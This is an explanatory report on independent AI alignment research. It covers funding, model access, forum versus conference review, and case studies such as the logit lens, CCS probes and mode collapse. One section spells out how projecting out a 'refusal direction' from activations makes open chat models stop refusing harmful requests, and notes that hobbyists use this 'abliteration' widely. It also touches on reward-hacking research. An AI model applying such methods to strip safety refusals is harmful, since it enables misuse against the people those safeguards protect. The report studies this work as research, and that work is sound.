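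|---|---|---|
| Free notebook running an open-weight model | Read and change activations, and fine-tune small models | The developer's training data, and models too large for the processor |
| API credits for a closed model | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Weights, activations and training data |
| Researcher access programme | Use an API with free credits or extra permissions | The same, unless the developer grants an exception |
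| Fine-tuning service for a closed model | Train the model on new examples and test the result | Weights, activations and the original training data |

A free hosted notebook lets a researcher inspect a model's internals, which API credit does not, but the models it can run are weaker. Memory is often the first limit. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140, not counting activations. A researcher who needs the larger model has to rent several GPUs or use a shared service such as NDIF.

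API access costs less to set up because the company supplies the hardware. API access with fine-tuning was enough to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but discovering glitch tokens also took downloaded models. Rumbelow and Watkins first found the strange strings in those models' embeddings, then used OpenAI's interface to test them on GPT-3. In both cases, outsiders could see only the closed models' output, so they had to look for causes in open-weight models and hope that the effect worked the same way there.

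Independent researchers can't replicate large-scale reinforcement learning because developers keep their training tasks and reward systems private, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training even if they had them. They can run small versions. In March 2026, a Manifund regrantor gave $8,000 to a project on preventing reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. At $3 an hour, that would pay for about 2,700 processor hours. Such a project can show that a remedy works on a small model, but someone at a laboratory would have to test it in a training run thousands of times larger.

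OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it explains its $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project. It keeps for itself the work that depends on frontier models, and it wants outsiders to explore conceptual ideas that might matter if today's methods stop working. This is a sensible use of scarce access, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. Some of the most useful independent work has tested existing products, which requires access that companies control.

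### Money from the laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the UK's Alignment Project. A company can influence the research without rejecting any critical proposals, because applicants may decide not to write them. Similar funding exists outside the UK. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a pool of more than $10 million from AI developers and charitable funders.

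OpenAI says its money only let the Alignment Project fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. The dates support this for the first round, since UK AISI planned to decide in November 2025 and OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026. But *How to apply* says each funder may review and score full applications by its own criteria, so a funder could influence which projects are chosen in any later round. Publishing those scores and the subjects of rejected proposals would let outsiders check whether projects critical of a funder do worse.

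Researchers who refuse company money can still depend on a few large funders or on wealth tied to AI companies. The Long-Term Future Fund historically got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy and tried to rely on it less. Much of the new charitable money comes from employees of AI companies, whose wealth depends on their employers' success. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs, and in 2026 it asked people with that background to fund part of their own regranting budgets.

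Manifund lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among its 2025 regrantors. He directed about $450,000 in that cycle, more than a fifth of the total, according to Manifund's records. The money came from donors, not from Google, and his largest grant went to Forethought, a group that studies how society should handle the arrival of very capable AI. Still, an applicant who had criticised Google DeepMind might hesitate to ask him for funding. Manifund's other regrantors can approve grants without his agreement. Having several funders who decide separately probably protects a researcher's independence more than having one with no connection to the industry.

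### Short grants and slow research

Grants of a few months suit questions that a researcher can answer in that time. The researcher also has to start looking for more money well before the grant ends, and a striking early result makes that easier. This could help explain why so much independent work consists of small experiments and new tools, and why few outsiders spend years on a difficult theoretical problem.

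Funders reply that a short grant is a cheap way to find out who deserves a longer one. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. If so, a funder may well find more good projects with ten grants of $25,000 than with one of $250,000. Regrantors can also add money as a project develops. Joel Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, four grants totaling $72,000 over six months.

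Grants work better for starting projects than for keeping them going. Bloom's six-month grant helped to create SAELens, but people still have to fix and update the library years later, when it no longer looks like a promising new idea. TransformerLens was already standard software in its field when it needed $18,000 in what its funding request called "bridge funding".

The Alignment Project recommends 6 to 24 months for most of its grants. But it recommends only 4 to 6 months for projects that UK AISI funds directly, with work to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement. When applicants asked how they could hire someone in that time, UK AISI told them to build recruitment into their timetable. A lone researcher who is ready to start has an advantage if an institution will employ them.

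## How reliable forum results are

Much independent work first appears as a forum post, before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Funders and other researchers who want to build on it have to judge for themselves whether it is right or rely on the forum's own checks.

Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong, and the Alignment Forum shows a selection of LessWrong's posts on alignment. The forum opened as a trial in July 2018 and officially that October, replacing the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders thought an online forum could provide faster and more thorough peer review than a conference or journal.

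### Who may post, and who checks

In about 2021, according to *Welcome and FAQ*, between 50 and 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum without review and promote other people's work from LessWrong. They were researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center, and their collaborators. People without such connections had to start on LessWrong. An administrator once said that people usually became members by writing comments that members promoted, doing alignment work that the administrators already knew and respected, or attending certain events. Members promote posts they find worth reading, so a promoted post has not necessarily been checked.

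Readers vote on LessWrong posts, and votes from users with a better record on the site count for more. Votes affect how prominently the site displays a post, but they don't record whether the voter checked the mathematics or just liked the idea. LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts that are about a year old or more. By then, later work has sometimes shown whether a post was right.

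*Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post, reports that many people in the field wanted more review, but its author hesitated to set up an official process because alignment has few agreed standards of quality. In a comment on that post, one reader doubted that the yearly review would help much, because forum commenters rarely engaged with details and often knew too little about machine learning to judge a paper. Another commenter gave authors feedback privately, where other readers could not see it. They said that writing it for the public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because people with very different backgrounds would have to understand it.

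A forum reviewer who assessed a post and the paper behind it reported spending about eight hours, half of them rereading the paper and earlier work. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed some posts to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. When they asked for suggestions of posts to review, one author offered a post that had never received any feedback.

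### How commenters corrected the logit-lens post

*Interpreting GPT* got much more attention. In its first plots, GPT-2 seemed to jump most of the way from input to output in a single layer. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the KL divergence from the input instead of from the final prediction.

This matters because KL divergence is not a distance. It depends on direction and can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The table gives a made-up example with two words, A and B, with A as the input.

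| | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(final ‖ this row) | KL(input ‖ this row) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 99.9% | 0.1% | 8.50 bits | 0 bits |
| First layer | 50% | 50% | 0.53 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Final layer | 10% | 90% | 0 bits | 3.31 bits |

The first layer seems to cover 94% of the change from the input to the final prediction when divergence is measured against the final prediction, since the divergence falls from 8.50 bits to 0.53. The figure is only 30% when divergence is measured from the input. The first measure is so large at the input because B has almost no probability there but is very likely at the final layer. The triangle inequality also fails, because the divergences from the final layer to the first layer and from the first layer to the input add up to about 4.5 bits, little more than half of the direct 8.50.

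In GPT-2, the input distribution puts nearly all its probability on the input token t, so the new measure is approximately

KL(input ‖ layer) ≈ −log p_layer(t)

The plotted value measures how unlikely the input token is to be the next token, according to a layer's prediction. On the new plots, nostalgebraist still found a fast jump after the input, but it was far smaller. No value reached 30, the top of the colour scale. The largest values in the original plots were much greater than 30, and nostalgebraist had capped the scale at 30 so that other differences would be visible.

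The correction is easy to miss. *interpreting GPT* has a note at the top about the new section, but the new plots are in an addendum near the end. The overview still describes the inputs as "immediately converted to a very different representation", so someone who reads only the overview will learn the stronger claim.

In the comments, one reader who had looked at Hugging Face's code thought that GPT-2 used separate matrices for input and output, which would have made the post's description wrong. Nostalgebraist settled the question by pointing to the two lines of OpenAI's original code that use the same matrix. Another reader reported that a change in Hugging Face's software was affecting the post's notebook.

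Nobody involved seems to have known at first about an earlier paper that used essentially the same technique on BERT. A reviewer who specialised in language models might have noticed the overlap before publication. Forum readers were good at finding errors that careful reading of the post or its code could reveal, but slower to find one that required knowing the literature.

### What conference review adds

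| | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Machine learning conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Time of checking | After posting, sometimes years later | Before acceptance, usually over several months |
| Reviewers | Anyone who is interested | Several assigned researchers |
| Running the code | Up to the reader | Not normally required |
| What readers see | The post, votes and comments | The paper, and at some conferences the reviews |

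A conference's main advantage is that somebody has to read every paper sent out for review, even an unfashionable one. But that person may not know the subject well. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes a conference's papers, says that assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability, "not necessarily expertise". A single decision date also left no time to replace a reviewer who didn't submit a review. The journal switched to year-round submissions in October 2026 to fix both problems.

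NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its decisions are by sending some papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Alina Beygelzimer and the other organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

These rates are worse than they look, because most papers are rejected by both committees. In 2021 each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

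2 × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 35%

of them. The actual 23% splits about equally into papers that only the first committee accepted and papers that only the second did. Each group is therefore about 11.5% of the total, which is half of the 23% that a committee accepted. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee.

Much of this disagreement is probably about how interesting a paper is, not whether it is correct. Two committees can also agree on a paper and both miss the same mistake. The experiments are a reason not to treat a committee's decision as proof that a paper is right or wrong, but they don't show that forum comments are more reliable.

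More recently, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 conference one AI-written review, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, by an especially wide margin for finding technical errors. The AI reviewers were weaker at judging a paper's importance and sometimes misread the paper. Only 13.8% of human reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Forum authors can use similar tools before posting, so they may get some of the benefits of formal review without waiting for a conference.

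### A result that mostly held up

In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, based on work at MATS. They averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests and again over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction" r. They then removed that direction from every activation h:

h′ = h − (r̂·h)r̂

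where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). With the direction removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The full paper, which NeurIPS accepted, extended the test to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Hobbyists have since used the method, which they call abliteration, to remove refusals from many other open models. Their results are strong practical evidence that the method works, although it also makes misuse easier.

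The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as larger regions of activation space with the same effect. Removing one direction can be enough to disable refusal, even though others are also involved. Similarly, researchers at Cohere confirmed the glitch token phenomenon and improved the explanation for it.

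### A result with the wrong cause

In November 2022, the pseudonymous author janus published a LessWrong post titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. The post showed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave very similar answers each time it was asked an open question, and strongly favoured certain numbers when asked for a random one. Janus attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with rewards based on people's preferences.

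Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and OpenAI's documentation later confirmed this. The company had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had rated highly. Janus removed RLHF from the title and added a correction, but left most of the text unchanged.

The observations were still valid, and anyone with an OpenAI account could repeat them. But the explanation depended on training details that only OpenAI knew. Ordinary peer reviewers wouldn't have known those details either, though they might have asked the author for evidence that the model had been trained with RLHF.

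### A published result corrected on the forum

Forum authors also check academic papers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for telling from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. CCS needs no labelled examples and addresses much the same problem as ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

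CCS turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It then trains a linear probe to give each statement a probability p of being true. The probe minimises

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements 50% instead of favouring one. A probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that assigns 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. The paper appeared at ICLR 2023.

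In March 2023, Fabien Roger published *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* on the Alignment Forum. He had rerun contrast-consistent search (CCS) and compared it with random probes. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy without training. CCS did better, but not by a huge margin. He also found more than 20 probes at right angles to one another that were about as accurate as the one CCS had found. CCS had therefore found a direction related to truth, but there was little reason to think it was the place where the model stores its knowledge.

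That December, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained a deeper problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. A probe could answer (1, 0) whenever a question contains the word "banana" and (0, 1) otherwise. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero, but they would have nothing to do with truth. They proved that a zero-loss probe can be built this way from arbitrary features of a question. In one experiment they added an irrelevant word to each text, and the trained probe often detected that word instead of the right answer.

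Conference reviewers had accepted the CCS paper without these tests. Roger's post came out nine months before the more formal criticism, and its most useful addition was a simple baseline.

### Why forum posts go wrong

There is no systematic count of how many forum results replicate. The Alignment Forum has carried more than 2,000 posts, and people mostly recheck the famous ones, so the known cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. Somebody could instead draw 100 experimental posts at random and try to repeat them. If 60 held up, the margin of error would be

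1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.10

so the true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. At eight hours per post, the work would take one person about five months, and rerunning experiments would usually take longer than writing a review.

The most obvious risk is selected examples, like the few passages in the logit-lens plots, because readers cannot tell how typical they are. A public notebook helps by letting readers try their own text, but most will not do so.

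Missing baselines may do more damage. A probe's 75% accuracy is much less impressive if a random probe scores about as well. Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem, with scores nearly as good on untrained networks. The CCS case shows that conference papers can have the same weakness, but forum posts are more prone to it because commenters can't make a baseline a condition of publication, as reviewers can.

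A popular post may get dozens of expert comments while an obscure one gets none, and readers can easily mistake that silence for agreement. The organisers of a new alignment journal likewise think forums lack deep expert review for all but the most popular work.

Forum readers also share many assumptions about which risks matter and which explanations are plausible. When the same organisers announced their journal on LessWrong, one reader listed phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" that might make other academics feel the post was not meant for them. Critics from other fields are less likely to comment where they feel like outsiders. This could leave shared mistakes unchallenged, although it is hard to measure how often that happens.

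Machine-written submissions make it harder to judge forum results, because writing a plausible post now takes much less time than checking one. Jess Riedel, one of the new journal's managing editors, expects its editors to reject low-quality submissions by hand at first, whether or not a machine wrote them, but he doesn't know how soon they will need automated tools. One reader suggested that authors put down a deposit large enough to pay the reviewers if their submission proved worthless. This would discourage spam, but it would cost independent researchers more than those whose employers could pay.

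### The case for posting early

The best argument for publishing on forums is that waiting also has drawbacks. Roger's criticism would have been less useful if other researchers had spent nine months building on CCS before seeing it. Outsiders found the mistake in Conjecture's training code because the company had published an unfinished report that they could try to reproduce.

This defence depends on clear labels. A post that describes a result as preliminary, shows failed examples and includes code gives readers what they need to check the result. Labels don't always work. Lee Sharkey found that readers made too much of Conjecture's feature count even though it was hedged. The logit-lens and mode-collapse posts also suggest that correcting the original claim where it appears, instead of adding a note elsewhere, would be an easy improvement.

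An early post is most useful when a mistake would waste a few hours of its readers' computing time. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a deployed model is safe, and someone independent of the authors should repeat the result before anyone uses it for that.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

The *Alignment Journal* is an attempt to combine a forum's speed with more dependable checking. It pays reviewers and publishes a summary of their assessment with each accepted paper. This summary, which the organisers first called a "reviewer abstract", is supposed to tell readers what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. Authors who cannot agree on the wording with the reviewers can withdraw the paper.

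The organisers tried this out on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one, and $100 for writing the abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the cost was

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly, while replies after the conference were slower. The organisers described the trial before they had paid or surveyed the reviewers, so the trial showed that the process was workable but not that payment had improved the reviews.

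For the journal itself, they proposed higher rates as a starting point:

payment = m × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the summary

Here m is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper submitted a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one submitted two weeks early if they also wrote the summary. The organisers think an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Reviews would be relatively more expensive for independent work, since $3,000 is half of Manifund's median grant in its 2025 cycle. Some reviewers, including many government employees, could not accept the money.

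*The Alignment Journal* opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, after a period of inviting selected papers (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, provides its first year of funding.

The Alignment Journal will not review most of the kinds of work that made independent researchers influential. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, papers should make claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors will normally reject papers that report what someone found inside a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The original logit-lens post and the first report on glitch tokens would probably have failed this test.

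The journal welcomes counterexamples and refutations of published results. The proof that CCS can pick out arbitrary features would fit well. Roger's experiments might not, because the organisers told a reader that they wanted to begin with a narrow, mostly theoretical scope and did not yet plan to support replications of empirical work. This may help the journal build a reputation, but it leaves out the replications that are needed most, since somebody has to rerun the experiments in forum posts to check them.

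In late October 2026, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review on its home page. Three were theoretical and the fourth reviewed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The journal had filled three of their nine reviewer places and was inviting visitors to nominate themselves for the rest.
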